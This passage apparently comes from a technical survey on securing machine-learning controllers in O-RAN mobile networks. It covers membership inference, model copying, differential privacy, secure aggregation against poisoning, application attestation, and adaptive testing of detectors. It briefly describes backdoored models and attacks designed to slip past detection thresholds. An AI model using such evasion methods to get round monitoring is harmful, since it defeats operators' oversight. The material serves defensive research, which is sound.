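The attack did no better than guessing when the model was about as accurate on new data as on its training data. A large gap between the two accuracies means that the model has overfitted, or learned details of its training examples that do not hold elsewhere. But overfitting does not fully explain the leakage, because the last two models have almost the same gap and leak very different amounts. Shokri and colleagues found that models with more possible answers leak more, so a movement predictor that chooses among hundreds of cells could be at greater risk.

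How much a correct membership inference reveals depends on how the operator chose the training data. If the operator trained on all its customers, membership shows only that the person is a customer. If it trained on phones that had used a hospital's cell, membership shows that the person was at the hospital.

An operator can reduce the leakage by limiting overfitting. L2 regularization adds a penalty, λΣθ², to the loss to discourage large parameters. On a locally trained version of the 100-group shopping model, a moderate penalty reduced the attack's accuracy from 92% to 77% and raised the model's own accuracy on new data from 66% to 72%. A stronger penalty reduced the attack's accuracy to 53%, close to guessing, but lowered the model's accuracy to 63%.

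Returning only the chosen group, without confidence scores, reduced the attack's accuracy to 66%, while rounding the scores to one decimal place left it at 89%. Hiding the scores would suit a movement predictor whose users only need the next cell.

### Copying a model

A model that adds up weighted measurements is easy to copy exactly. If it uses ten measurements and an offset, it has 11 unknown numbers, and an attacker can solve for them with 11 suitably chosen queries. Rounded answers make the copy less exact. A neural network has thousands of parameters that can't be solved for so simply, so an attacker usually trains an imitation on the network's answers. Wu and colleagues report that Tramèr and colleagues used the outputs of commercial services from BigML and Amazon to reproduce the capabilities of the services' models.

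Gajjar and colleagues' surrogate for the interference xApp shows that an attacker can copy a network application's model without querying it. A movement predictor has many more possible outputs than that xApp, so copying it would probably require more observations, especially for rarely used cells.

Copying a model harms the vendor and can also make other attacks harder to detect. An attacker with a copy of the movement predictor can search for typical routes on their own computer, where the operator's query limits and logs have no effect. A copy is less useful for membership inference, because a model trained on the target's answers may not reproduce the small differences in confidence that reveal which records were in the target's training data.

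### Evidence from telecommunications models

In their 2024 analysis of a traffic-steering xApp, Dayaratne and colleagues describe how a malicious xApp might find out whether a user's data was used to train a model that predicts throughput. This could suggest which cell the user had connected to or which application they had used. The analysis is an argument and includes no experiment.

One of the proposed methods, altering a user's stored data and watching the steering decisions, cannot reliably show whether the model was trained on that user's data. The steering system reads the user's current measurements whenever it makes a decision, so changing them could change the decision even if the model had never trained on that user. To get a clear result, the attacker would have to wait until the operator retrained the model and then test it on unaltered data.

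The same paper describes two ways of copying the model. The malicious xApp could collect user data and the model's outputs from the SDL, or alter the inputs and observe how the outputs change. Gajjar and colleagues later carried out an attack much like the first.

Dayaratne and colleagues cite a 2022 article by Shi and Sagduyu that presents a membership inference attack on deep-learning classifiers of wireless signals and a defence against it. Learning that a classifier was trained on a particular radio signal would tell an attacker something about the device that sent it, but not where the device's owner had been over the past month. The article is therefore weak evidence about models trained on movement or traffic records.

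In *FLINT*, published in July 2026, Shuvo, Ashik and Hossain listened to the radio traffic of a federated learning session on a real 5G testbed and tried to identify what type of neural network a device was training. The traffic was encrypted, but a 5G base station also broadcasts unencrypted scheduling messages, which show when it serves each temporary device identifier, in which direction and with how much data.

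Federated training leaves a pattern in these messages. The device downloads the shared model, sends almost nothing while it trains, and then uploads its update. Models with more parameters produce larger updates, and training time varies with the model's design. The attacker uses three classifiers based on how activity is spread over time, how regular the rounds are, and how they change from one to the next. A fourth model combines their outputs.

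The system distinguished three families of neural network with an average F1 score of 0.930 after five minutes of observation. F1 combines the share of identifications that are correct with the share of cases found, and a perfect score is 1. A simpler method based on overall traffic statistics scored 0.834. The evaluation appears to divide the five-minute windows at random, so windows from the same training session may be in both the training and test sets. If so, the system would score lower on sessions it had never seen.

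When the traffic came from something other than the three families, the system wrongly assigned 88.9% of it to one of them. A real cell carries mostly video, messages and web pages, so an attacker would first need a reliable way to find the federated learning traffic. The testbed had only three participating devices.

Shuvo and colleagues argue that knowing the type of model makes later attacks more precise, and they demonstrate one such attack, jamming. When they jammed a device that was training an image-type network, the average round took 243 seconds instead of 44, because the server waits for every participant. The final accuracy hardly changed. Jamming any participant would hold up the round, whatever type of model it was training, so the harm is conventional under the replacement test.

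The attack reveals only a family of designs, not the parameters or anything about the training data. The models were being trained on user devices and did not control the network. Base stations that train a shared controller would normally exchange updates over the operator's own links, which a radio receiver near the cell could not observe in this way.

None of these studies inverts a control model in a working network. Adharapurapu and colleagues rank leakage through models, including inversion, among the most significant privacy threats to O-RAN, but they cite no case of it. The evidence for the threat comes from results on other kinds of data and from the arguments above, so the size of the risk to a deployed steering or energy-saving model is unknown.

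### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect a result. The training process adds random noise, so the same data can produce slightly different models. Adharapurapu and colleagues give the standard definition. A randomized process K has ε-differential privacy if, for any two datasets D₁ and D₂ that differ in at most one record, and any set S of possible outputs,

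Pr[K(D₁) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[K(D₂) ∈ S]

A smaller ε gives more privacy. The definition also limits membership inference. Let D₁ contain a subscriber's record, let D₂ be the same data without it, and let S be the set of models for which the attacker answers "member". The probability on the left is then the attacker's chance of correctly identifying a member, and the probability on the right is the chance of a false positive. At ε = 1, e^ε is about 2.72, so an attack with a 1% false positive rate can identify at most about 2.7% of members.

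The limit holds for any attack on the model, including those not yet invented, so it is a stronger guarantee than passing a test against known attacks. It weakens quickly as ε grows. At ε = 5, e^ε is about 148, and the same calculation sets no limit because 148 times 1% is more than 100%.

The privacy guarantee also depends on what counts as one record. If each record is a single handover, the guarantee at ε = 1 protects one handover. A subscriber with 200 handovers in the data gets a guarantee of only ε = 200, which is worthless. For a movement predictor, the operator should treat a subscriber's whole trace as one record, which requires more noise.

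Differential privacy is meant to preserve patterns shared by many people, so model inversion can still recover typical routes. Differential privacy also does little to stop anyone from copying the model.

### The accuracy cost on network data

The noise makes results less accurate. Adharapurapu and colleagues expect worse predictions, less accurate network measurements and more false alarms from anomaly detectors, but give no figures for network data. Shokri and colleagues warn that small values of ε may reduce a model's accuracy considerably.

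Noise added to protect privacy distorts small counts the most. Suppose the operator publishes the number of active users in a cell, which one subscriber can change by at most one. A standard method adds noise from a Laplace distribution with a standard deviation of √2/ε, or about 1.4 users at ε = 1. In a cell with 200 users, that is less than 1% of the count. In a cell with two users, the published number would round to zero or less about one time in nine, and an energy-saving rApp might treat the cell as empty.

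Repeated reports need far more noise, because their values of ε add up. If the operator publishes the count every second for an hour and wants a total of ε = 1, each of the 3,600 reports gets ε = 1/3,600. The noise then has a standard deviation of about 5,100 users, which makes the count useless. More precise methods of adding up the privacy loss allow less noise. Publishing one hourly average would be simpler for an rApp that plans hours ahead, but it would not work for an xApp that needs fresh readings every second.

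The usual way to train a model with differential privacy is to limit the size of each example's gradient and then add noise to the combined gradient, rather than to every reading. Adharapurapu and colleagues recommend adding noise to model updates in federated learning, because this generally preserves more accuracy than adding it to raw data. They leave the choice of ε to future work by standards bodies and industry groups.

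### Encrypting or disguising the data

Homomorphic encryption lets a program calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it. An xApp could process measurements it cannot read, and the operator would decrypt the result. The most general form can make data 100 to 10,000 times larger. It also needs an occasional step to remove accumulated errors, which takes from hundreds of milliseconds to several seconds, according to Adharapurapu and colleagues. That could take all the time available to the near-real-time RIC. Faster forms allow only a limited number of calculations in sequence.

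Encrypting data during the calculation also does not protect the result once someone decrypts it. If the movement predictor's confidence scores reveal who was in the training set, they still do after decryption. The same is true of secure multi-party computation, in which several parties calculate a joint result without showing one another their data. Adharapurapu and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest combining it with differential privacy or tighter control of the outputs.

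They are much less cautious about another proposal, which converts network measurements into images before sharing them, and claim that nobody can recover sensitive information as long as the conversion method stays secret. But the conversion is meant to lose no data, and a model must still find the useful patterns in the images. An attacker who obtains some measurements and the matching images might work out the conversion. Without a mathematical guarantee like that of differential privacy, the conversion only disguises the data and should not replace the other protections.

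### Secure aggregation hides poison too

Secure aggregation lets a server learn the total of the participants' updates without seeing any single update. In the version that *Secure Federated Learning in 5G Mobile Networks* proposes for the NWDAF, every pair of participants shares a secret and uses it to generate a new random number, called a mask, in each round. One of the pair adds the mask to its update and the other subtracts it, so the masks cancel when the server adds up the updates.

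Suppose three base stations have updates of 3, 5 and −2. The first and second share the mask 40, the first and third share 17, and the second and third share 60. They send:

- First station: 3 + 40 + 17 = 60
- Second station: 5 − 40 + 60 = 25
- Third station: −2 − 17 − 60 = −79

The total is 6, the same as 3 + 5 − 2. In the real scheme, the masks come from a very large range, so a masked update looks like a random number. The scheme also masks the number of training examples. The server would need help from nearly all the other participants to expose one station's update.

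If the third station fails before it sends anything, the total is 85, and the masks no longer cancel. An earlier design for phones includes steps to recover from this. The NWDAF version omits them to save communication, because network functions are expected to drop out much less often than phones.

Secure aggregation protects only the individual updates, so the final shared model can still leak information about its training data. An attacker can query it to infer whether a particular record was in that data, just as with a model trained in one place.

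Secure aggregation also makes poisoning harder to stop. In the earlier example of ten base stations, nine sent +1 and a hostile one sent −20. With secure aggregation, the server receives only the total, −11. The total would be the same if all ten stations had sent −1.1, so the server cannot detect the extreme value, and it cannot calculate the median. *Secure Federated Learning in 5G Mobile Networks* states that poison-resistant aggregation fails for this reason.

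As a compromise, the server could apply secure aggregation to small groups and compare the group totals. If the ten stations form five pairs, four pairs have a total of 2 and the hostile station's pair has −19. The median is 2, so the attack fails. But three hostile stations in different pairs could control three of the five totals, and therefore the median, although they make up only 30% of the participants. Larger groups reveal less about each station but allow each hostile station to corrupt more honest updates.

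The choice between hiding model updates and inspecting them for poison depends on whom the participants need protection from. The NWDAF scheme covers base stations that belong to one operator, which could often collect the raw data anyway. Hiding the updates still helps if an intruder takes over the central server, but inspecting them may matter more to that operator than hiding them from its own server. Competing operators that train a model together have more reason to hide their updates, but also more reason to worry that one of the others is poisoning the model.

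## Protecting the data path and limiting what the controller can do

Adversarial training and differential privacy change how a model learns. An operator can also protect the measurements on their way to the model and restrict what the network does with the model's outputs, without changing the model itself. These restrictions still work after an attacker has fooled the model.

### Certificates, signatures and roles

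Measurements sent to an xApp first cross the E2 interface, where O-RAN calls for IPsec, a standard that encrypts and authenticates network traffic. Encryption takes processor time, but in tests by Groen and colleagues it added at most 50 microseconds of processing delay, which is too little to justify leaving it off. The fastest algorithm could carry 1,370 megabits per second, hundreds of times the E2 traffic they measured.

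Gajjar and colleagues explain that O-RAN ties each xApp's identity to a certificate signed by the operator, and that the near-real-time RIC must authenticate an xApp before giving it access to the SDL. Role-based access control then grants the xApp the rights attached to its role. Attribute-based control can also base access on the xApp's function or the context it runs in. rApps go through a similar process.

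| Control | What it stops | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypted, authenticated connection | Outsiders who read or alter reports in transit | A false report from a unit with valid keys |
| Signed package | Changes to an application after signing | Harmful code, or a backdoored model, added before signing |
| Application certificate | An unregistered program posing as an approved one | An approved application that an attacker has taken over |
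| Role- or attribute-based access | Use of data outside the application's role | Misuse of rights that the role includes |

Operators can also weaken these controls by configuring them badly. NSA and CISA's *Open Radio Access Network Security Considerations* calls password logins weak and points out that O-RAN allowed them as an alternative to certificates for managing radio units. Gajjar and colleagues give the example of a role that lets an application write measurements when it only needs to read them.

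### Who may write to the shared data

The SDL divides its storage into namespaces. According to *Managing O-RAN Networks* (2024), applications in different namespaces are isolated from each other, while those in the same one share its data. Network measurements have to be shared, so the operator needs to separate permission to read from permission to write. For example, only one monitoring xApp could be allowed to write them. An rApp that cleans measurements could store its results under a new name and leave the originals unchanged, so another program could compare the two.

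This arrangement would have blocked the malicious xApps in the interference experiments, unless they had also taken over the monitoring xApp. It needs no change to the model and does not reduce its accuracy. But it works only if the database enforces the permissions, which it cannot do with the weak access controls that *Robust Anomaly Detection in O-RAN* notes.

Several proposals address this gap. *A Queryable Graph-Based Security Analysis Framework for O-RAN* (2026) lists a repository function that authenticates xApps with tokens, and access control based on tracing what programs do. Dayaratne and colleagues recommend giving each xApp only the data and functions its task requires, but leave open how to do this without slowing the controller too much. *Zero-Trust Strategies for O-RAN Cellular Networks* (Katsis, Karim and Bertino, 2025) also lists the precise scope of an application's permissions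 as an unsolved problem. Permissions should cover commands as well as data, so that an rApp that saves energy in one district cannot control cells in another.

### Checking an application while it runs

A signature covers the package that the supplier delivered, but an attacker may alter the program later, in the server's memory. Alimohammadi, Şahin and colleagues (2026), in *rApp/xApp Attestation*, propose that the RIC check running applications repeatedly:

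1. The RIC sends the application a new random number.
2. A small agent inside the application combines this number with the program code in memory and computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any of the code changes.
3. The RIC does the same calculation on a trusted copy of the code and compares the two hashes.

Because the number is new each time, an attacker cannot replay an old answer. In a prototype with an xApp of about 10 megabytes, the whole exchange took less than 40 milliseconds with each of four hash functions. The prototype detected changes to existing code and newly injected code, but missed changes outside executable memory. It skips writable memory because its contents change in normal operation.

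That gap matters for machine learning because a neural network's parameters are data, which programs commonly load into writable memory. An attacker who replaced the parameters there could change the xApp's decisions without changing the hash. The prototype's tests did not include this case. An operator could hash the parameters separately if they stay fixed between updates, but not if the controller keeps learning while in service.

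Attestation also cannot detect a backdoor that the supplier planted before delivery, because the trusted copy contains it too. Since the agent runs inside the program it is checking, an attacker might keep a clean copy of the code and compute the hash on that. Alimohammadi and colleagues acknowledge that software-only checks have a weak foundation, and suggest adding security hardware where it is available.

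An earlier prototype, described in *Towards a Multi-Layer Defence Framework for Securing Near-Real-Time Operations in Open RAN*, ran the check every five seconds and detected every code injection tested. An xApp that decides every 250 milliseconds could still make up to 20 bad decisions between checks. The load on the RIC could also become a problem. If each of 50 applications took 40 milliseconds to check and the RIC checked them in turn, checking would occupy two of every five seconds. Nobody has yet measured the method with many applications on a busy controller.

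O-RAN's specifications do not require any such check. One of its technical reports lists hash verification as a possible requirement but raises doubts about its feasibility, which the prototype's timings address.

### Recording where training data came from

Attestation covers only the program, so an operator needs separate records of the training data. For each batch of measurements, the operator could record the unit that sent it, the time, and every application that changed it. For each model, the operator would list the batches used in training. Storing a hash of each batch would reveal later changes, provided the attacker cannot rewrite the hashes too.

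If an operator discovers that one distributed unit has been sending false reports since March, it can use records of where training data came from to find every model trained on those reports and retrain it without that unit's data. Without such records, the operator must either discard all the data collected since March or hope that the damage was small. The records would not have exposed the false reports, because they identify the source of the data without verifying its accuracy.

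Buying a finished xApp makes this harder, since the supplier holds the training data. Katsis and colleagues criticize an earlier survey for leaving out training metadata, benchmark datasets and reproducible builds, all of which would help an operator verify a model it cannot inspect. A software bill of materials, which NSA and CISA recommend, lists a program's components but doesn't normally include the measurements used to train its model. Perin, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy, Explainable, and Sustainable Decentralized Intelligence for 6G Networks*, propose filtering out anomalous data before training. None of these proposals comes with measurements of how much poisoning it would prevent in a control model.

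### Does the measurement make sense?

An operator can also test whether a measurement is believable before a model uses it. The simplest test applies physical limits. A cell cannot use more than 100% of its resource blocks, and the amount of data waiting to be sent cannot be negative. Limits on combinations of measurements are stricter. For example, if one block can carry at most 2 megabits per second, a device with five blocks cannot receive 40 megabits per second.

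A second test compares the traffic reported by neighbouring cells with the traffic the core is sending to them. Suppose three cells report 20, 30 and 10 megabits per second, while the core is sending 140 to the same area. The reports are 80 short, so at least one is wrong, although the totals do not show which. This comparison is most useful to the energy-saving rApp just before it switches off a cell reported as empty.

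Independent sensors can help identify a false report. A radio unit generally draws more power when it transmits more, so a meter on its power supply should show a difference between an idle cell and a full one. The meter needs its own connection and credentials. If its readings pass through the same compromised unit as the report, the attacker can change both.

All these checks need some tolerance, because counters cover slightly different periods and radio conditions vary. An attacker who knows the tolerance can stay within it, but this limits how much they can change the data. Gajjar and colleagues' attack on the energy-saving rApp succeeded far less often with changes of up to 0.1 than with changes of up to 0.5, so a check that reliably caught anything above 0.1 would have prevented most of its successes. This benefit is inferred, because none of the studies discussed here tested such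 a comparison with neighbours, the core or a power meter.

In *Towards a Multi-Layer Defence Framework*, a learned detector running as an xApp examines sequences of ten reports, stores those it classifies as genuine and drops the rest. It caught 98–99% of false records and wrongly flagged 0.01–0.02% of genuine ones. Together with a second filter for known malicious messages, it delayed the data by about 7 milliseconds with 50 devices and 77 milliseconds with 500. The longer delay is acceptable for a loop that runs once a second. xApps that cannot wait may read the unchecked reports, but they lose the protection.

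### A small error rate and many alarms

A false-alarm rate that looks negligible in a paper can overwhelm an operations team. An xApp that makes ten decisions a second makes 864,000 a day. If a detector checks each one with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, it raises 864 false alarms a day. At five minutes each, investigating them would take 72 hours of work a day, enough to occupy nine people on eight-hour shifts.

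The learned detector's false-alarm rate is five to ten times lower, but it checks every device's record. Fifty devices that each report once a second produce 4.32 million records a day, so even a rate of 0.01–0.02% means 432 to 864 false alarms a day. If an attacker falsified one device's reports for one minute, the detector would flag about 59 of the 60 false records, but those would make up only 6–12% of the day's alarms.

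The detector would probably perform worse on a real network. The testbed did not simulate fading or interference, which make genuine measurements fluctuate, and the detector's training and test data came from the same emulator.

Waiting for two alarms in a row can still let false alarms through, because this detector's consecutive sequences share nine of their ten records and one odd reading can set off a whole run of alarms. If errors were independent, two in a row at 0.1% each would happen once in a million pairs, or less than once a day. Treating all alarms from one cell within, say, ten minutes as a single incident is more realistic, but it means accepting that the attacker may have those ten minutes.

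Slower decisions are much easier to check. An rApp that decides every 15 minutes makes 96 decisions a day, so the same 0.1% rate gives one false alarm in about ten days. The number of false alarms an operator can tolerate also depends on the response. Dropping one record does little harm, so an operator can do it automatically hundreds of times a day, but taking a cell out of automatic control that often would make the controller pointless.

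### How a limit on switched-off cells contains the damage

Some false measurements will reach the controller, and some models will have backdoors that no detector finds. A separate program can still block an action that would do too much harm.

A district might have ten capacity cells, each able to carry 100 units of traffic, above a coverage layer that can carry 300. Evening demand is 1,000 units. At night it falls to 200, so the coverage layer can carry it alone. If each capacity cell uses 1 kilowatt, switching off all ten from midnight to six saves 60 kilowatt-hours.

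An attacker fools the rApp into ordering all ten off in the evening. The safe limit k on the number of cells off at once follows from the capacity that has to remain:

k ≤ N − (D − C₀)/C = 10 − (1,000 − 300)/100 = 3

N is the number of capacity cells, D is the highest demand, C₀ is the capacity of the coverage layer, and C is the capacity of one capacity cell.

| Most cells off at once | Evening traffic without service | Energy saved per night |
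|---|---|---|
| No limit | 70% | 60 kWh |
| 5 | 20% | 30 kWh |
| 4 | 10% | 24 kWh |
| 3 | 0% | 18 kWh |

With a limit of three, the attack causes no loss of service, however wrong the model's output is. The limit also eliminates 70% of the savings every night, even when there is no attack.

A limit that varies by time of day sacrifices much less of the energy savings. The operator could allow three cells off during the day and all ten between midnight and six, which keeps the full 60 kilowatt-hours. It would still lose some savings on quiet public holidays, and it would fail on New Year's Eve, when demand is high at midnight. D must also come from records that the attacker cannot alter. Otherwise, the attacker could loosen the limit by poisoning the demand history.

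The example assumes that any cell in the district can take over any user, but in practice the limit has to apply to each coverage area. In Gajjar and colleagues' emulated attack, a limit of one switched-off capacity cell per coverage cell would have kept one of the two capacity cells on, although nobody has tested how much throughput that would have preserved.

Limiting the rate of switch-offs is a further safeguard. If the program allows one every 15 minutes, the first three in the evening do no harm, and the fourth leaves 10% of traffic without service. An independent check of user throughput, like the reactivation rule in *ONDT*, then has 15 minutes to stop the fifth. At night, staggering the switch-offs reduces the 60 kilowatt-hours saved by 11.25, or about 19%.

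The operator should also limit how soon a cell can switch back on, because rapid switching is itself harmful. *Towards a Multi-Layer Defence Framework* describes an attack that repeatedly switches radio units on and off, forcing large numbers of handovers. A minimum time between changes limits that harm even if the attack goes undetected. An exception for restoring service in an emergency would be sensible, provided the cell then stays on for a while.

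These limits should be kept outside the rApp they restrain, since an attacker who altered the rApp could otherwise remove them. They should also apply before a command leaves the controller. *Experimental evaluation of xApp Conflict Mitigation Framework in O-RAN* (2025) describes an agent that forwards all control messages to the connected base station unit, so it would also forward a harmful but correctly formed command.

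### Conflicting commands and rollback

Two applications can each stay within their own limits and still cause an outage together. One might switch off three cells while another lowers the transmission power of their neighbours. *Understanding O-RAN* (2022) describes a conflict-mitigation component that decides which xApp prevails or narrows the scope of an action before it takes effect. The open-source near-real-time RIC did not include this component at the time.

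Conflict mitigation was designed to resolve conflicting requests from applications that haven't been compromised. If it always favours the application with the highest priority, an attacker who controls that application can override the others in every conflict. For security, the operator also needs to limit the combined effect of the applications, for example by setting a minimum capacity for the area that their requests cannot reduce.

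When an operator finds that a model is faulty, the next step is to restore an earlier version. Liang and Zhang (2026), in *Security and Privacy in O-RAN for 6G*, note that O-RAN's modular design lets operators update individual components without replacing the whole system, which should make this easier. But an older model is safe only if it was trained before the poisoning, and the operator needs records of the training data to know that. Applications may also keep their working state in the SDL, where it survives a rollback, as *Managing O-RAN Networks* explains. A restored xApp could therefore start from the same false data that misled the newer version.

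### Provoking the fallback on purpose

If the model or its inputs look unreliable, the controller can return to a fixed rule. For energy saving, the safest rule is to leave every capacity cell on. An attacker could deliberately trigger this rule by sending reports so obviously false that the detector is certain to notice them.

In the district above, a permanent fallback would use an extra 60 kilowatt-hours a night, and no user would lose service. That is much better than an evening outage, but it would still satisfy an attacker who wants to raise the operator's costs. Even without an attacker, 24 evenly spaced false alarms a day would keep the learned controller switched off permanently if each caused one hour of fallback.

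Falling back to a timetable based on past demand would use less energy than leaving every cell on. The timetable would switch cells off at night without using current measurements, so false reports could not influence it. The operator can also limit the fallback to the cells whose reports look wrong, and ask an engineer to investigate if the fallback is triggered repeatedly.

Other controllers have no such harmless default. A fixed division of capacity among network slices may break a service guarantee whenever demand is unusual, and an attacker who knows the rule can trigger the fallback at that moment. Perin and colleagues suggest treating a model's uncertainty as a sign of manipulated input. If that uncertainty also triggers the fallback, an attacker only has to make the model uncertain, without causing a wrong decision.

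The response to an alarm can do more damage than the false data. One policy in *Towards a Multi-Layer Defence Framework* blocks a base station unit whose measurements deviate significantly. An intruder who could alter an uncompromised unit's reports in transit could therefore get that unit cut off from the controller. The attestation policy carries a similar risk because it is more likely to block an xApp immediately if the xApp has an important job. Altering a few bytes of a competitor's traffic-steering xApp would be enough to remove it from service. Before using automatic blocking, an operator needs to make sure that the network runs acceptably without the blocked unit or application.

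## How robustness is tested and what standards and law require

An operator that has hardened its models and limited its controllers still has to test whether these protections work, and the results depend heavily on which attacker the testers imitate and what they measure. Standards bodies and lawmakers have begun to ask for such protections, although many of their documents are non-binding studies.

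### What a test should report

A test report should describe the attacker, the size of the alteration, how often the attack succeeded and what happened to the network.

Habler and colleagues separate the attacker's access from the attacker's knowledge. Access is what the attacker can do, such as querying the model for its confidence scores, seeing only its final decisions, or altering the training records, their labels or the signals from a phone. Knowledge ranges from the model's exact design and settings to a general idea of its task. For example, an xApp developer may be able to overwrite measurements without knowing which model reads them, while someone who has downloaded an open-source model may know all its parameters but control only one phone. The label "white-box" describes only knowledge, so a report also needs to state the attacker's access.

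The size of an alteration is easiest to judge in the original units, such as percentage points of resource-block use, because a network engineer can then tell whether anyone would notice it. A poisoning test should give the share of training records the attacker changed, and a radio test the attacker's power at the receiver relative to the legitimate signal.

An attack's success rate should count only decisions that the model got right before the attack. Suppose an attack cuts a model's accuracy from 90% to 45%. The model is now wrong 55% of the time, but it was already wrong 10% of the time. If the attack corrected none of the old mistakes, it made 45 of every 90 correct decisions wrong, a success rate of 50%.

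A short test can also miss a weakness. If each independent attack attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that none of 100 attempts succeeds is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰, which is still 5% when p is about 3%. A model that passes a 100-attempt test could therefore fail about three times a day if it makes a decision every 15 minutes and an attacker targets each one.

Every test also needs two comparisons. Comparing the attack with random changes of the same size shows how much the attacker gained by calculating the changes, and the replacement test shows whether the attack depended on machine learning at all. Several of the radio experiments lacked one or both comparisons.

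For the network, testers can measure throughput, the share of data blocks that arrive with errors, and the share of time a slice misses its SLA. Averages can hide serious harm. If one of 100 equally active users loses service completely, average throughput falls by only 1%, so a report should also give figures for the worst-served users.

### Lower accuracy need not mean worse service

Suppose an energy-saving model decides every 15 minutes whether one capacity cell should be on, and makes 1,000 correct decisions when nobody interferes. The cell uses 1 kilowatt. At busy times it carries 60 megabits per second that neighbouring cells have no room for. The table compares two attacks on this model.

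| Attack | Wrong decisions | Accuracy | Traffic without service | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the cell on when it is empty | 100 | 90% | None | 25 kWh wasted |
| Switches the cell off at busy times | 5 | 99.5% | About 34 gigabytes | 1.25 kWh saved |

The attack that keeps the cell on causes 20 times as many errors, but no customer notices it. The other attack barely changes the accuracy and improves the energy figures, but customers lose service for a total of 75 minutes.

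The size of a forecasting error can be misleading in the same way. If the controller switches a cell off when its forecast load is below 20%, a forecast of 18% for a cell at 22% switches it off, although the error is only four points. A forecast of 60% for a cell at 90% is off by 30 points but doesn't change the decision to keep the cell on.

The harm also depends on the safeguards around the model. A limit on how many cells can be switched off may prevent harm even when the model's output is badly wrong. Testers should therefore run the attack without the safeguards to measure the model's weakness, and again with them to see what customers would experience.

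### Datasets, emulators, radios and live networks

Each test setting leaves out something that matters in a working network.

| Setting | What it can establish | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded data | Whether an attack changes decisions, across many cells and months | What the network would have done after a changed decision |
| Simulator or emulator | How decisions and traffic affect each other, with many users and repeatable attacks | Any effect its designers did not include |
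| Radio testbed | Whether an attack survives real signals, hardware and delays | Scale, because most have only a few devices |
| Live network, model's output disconnected | How the model and its detectors behave on current data | The consequences of the model's decisions |
| Live network, model in control | The effect on real customers | Attacks too dangerous to try |

Recorded data are a limited test of control models because they contain the results of the old controller's decisions. If an attack makes the new model switch a cell off at six, the recording still shows that cell carrying traffic at seven. The Milan forecasting experiment could therefore measure bad forecasts, but not dropped calls. The backdoored slicing xApp ran in a complete control loop, but with only one phone.

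Operators rarely share data from their networks. In *2026.02 IORS* (2026), the Institute for Telecommunication Sciences, a US government laboratory, summarizes a talk whose presenter warned that sensitive operator data are scarce and that simulated data often have to replace them. The presenter also wanted models tested in realistic emulated environments before anyone deploys them on live networks. A digital twin can provide such an environment, but if an operator builds it from poisoned records, it will reproduce the errors the attacker introduced.

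ETSI's *Security aspects of using AI/ML techniques in telecom sector* (2025) says that because telecommunications systems are critical infrastructure, operators may need a separate test bed for training and evaluating new models. They can use live data there, but the model should have no connection to the systems that would act on its output. A model trained offline is evaluated entirely in the test bed. If a model keeps learning in service, it needs continuous evaluation both inside and outside the test bed.

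A test result applies only to the version of the model tested. An operator that retrains a forecasting model every week produces 52 versions a year, any of which could have learned from poisoned data. Testing them all by hand would be slow and expensive.

### Automating the search for bad decisions

*AI Testing Framework for Next-G O-RAN Networks* (Tang, Shah and colleagues, 2022) proposes an automated framework that tests a model's decisions, vulnerability and security. A central "master" manages many end devices, called "actors", in distributed tests. The framework uses AI to choose what to try next as it explores the range of decisions the model can make. It supports both simulation and tests with software-defined radios, whose signal processing runs largely in software.

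Such a search has to be selective because there are too many possible inputs to test them all. Eight measurements with ten levels each have 100 million combinations, which an xApp that makes four decisions a second would take about 289 days to process. A model that reads 20 time steps at once has far more possible inputs. A search that learns from earlier results can concentrate on promising areas, which is how *Plan2Cleanse* found backdoor triggers that random inputs almost never set off.

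Testers can use end devices to imitate a hostile phone or a jammer. To imitate a malicious xApp, they would also need a program inside the RIC that alters stored measurements. Even if the search finds no weakness, the model may still have one.

### Testing against an attacker who knows the defence

Many defences look strong because the test attacker ignores them. In an adaptive test, the attacker knows how the defence works and designs the attack to get past it. With a detector, the attacker's problem becomes

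max over δ of H(x + δ), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε and r(x + δ) ≤ τ

Here H is the harm that the altered input causes, r is the detector's suspicion score and τ is the level at which it raises an alarm. An ordinary test leaves out the second condition, so the attacker does not try to keep r low.

Suppose a detector compares each cell's reported load with an estimate from core traffic and raises an alarm if they differ by more than ten percentage points. The controller switches off any cell whose reported load is below 20%. An attacker who knows nothing about the detector reports a cell at 90% as 10%, and the detector catches every such report. An attacker who knows the ten-point limit reports a cell at 28% as 19%. The detector raises no alarm, and the controller switches the cell off.

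The ordinary test would give a detection rate of 100%, and the adaptive test would give 0%. But the detector still helps, because this attacker can switch off only cells with a real load below 30%. The harm an attacker can still do is therefore a better measure of the defence than the detection rate.

A reasonable adaptive test has four steps:

1. The testers give the attacker a full description of the defence, including its thresholds. They withhold only secrets that the operator could really keep, such as cryptographic keys.
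2. The attacker searches for inputs that mislead the model and pass the defence at the same time.
3. The attacker also tries methods that do not need the model's own gradients, such as a surrogate model or trial and error, in case the defence only weakens those gradients.
4. The testers raise the budget until the attacker can replace the whole input. If the attack still fails often, and the model and its defence accept some inputs that lead to the wrong decision, then the attack itself is probably faulty.

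The missing-brick trigger in the game Breakout came from this kind of test, and it defeated a filter that had removed a more obvious trigger. Most of the network defences have not been put through an equivalent test.

An insider, the detector's supplier or anyone who can read its open-source code is more likely to know the details of an operator's detector than someone with a single phone. A patient attacker can also learn the detector's thresholds by trial and error. Testers can report the results of both the ordinary and the adaptive attack. A large gap between them means the protection depends mostly on secrecy.

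### Scoring the risks

An operator can't run adaptive tests for every attack on every model, so it has to decide which ones to examine first. Habler and colleagues offer a scoring method for this. The operator picks a use case and an attacker, grades how bad each kind of result would be, and answers questions about the data, the model and what the attacker can do. The tool then calculates

Risk = effectiveness × impact × likelihood

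Effectiveness runs from 0 to 1 and reflects how well the attack technique worked in earlier research. Impact runs from 2 for "very low" to 10 for "very high". Likelihood is the average grade, from 0 to 1, for the capabilities the attack needs.

They applied the method to hostile phones that attack a traffic-steering model. The table shows some of the results, with the highest score for each technique.

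| Attack | Effectiveness | Likelihood | Impact | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-box poisoning | 1 | 0.790 | 10 | 7.90 |
| White-box evasion | 1 | 0.729 | 10 | 7.29 |
| Evasion with a surrogate model | 0.8 | 0.657 | 10 | 5.26 |
| White-box data reconstruction | 1 | 0.783 | 6 | 4.70 |
| White-box membership inference | 0.8 | 0.780 | 4 | 2.50 |

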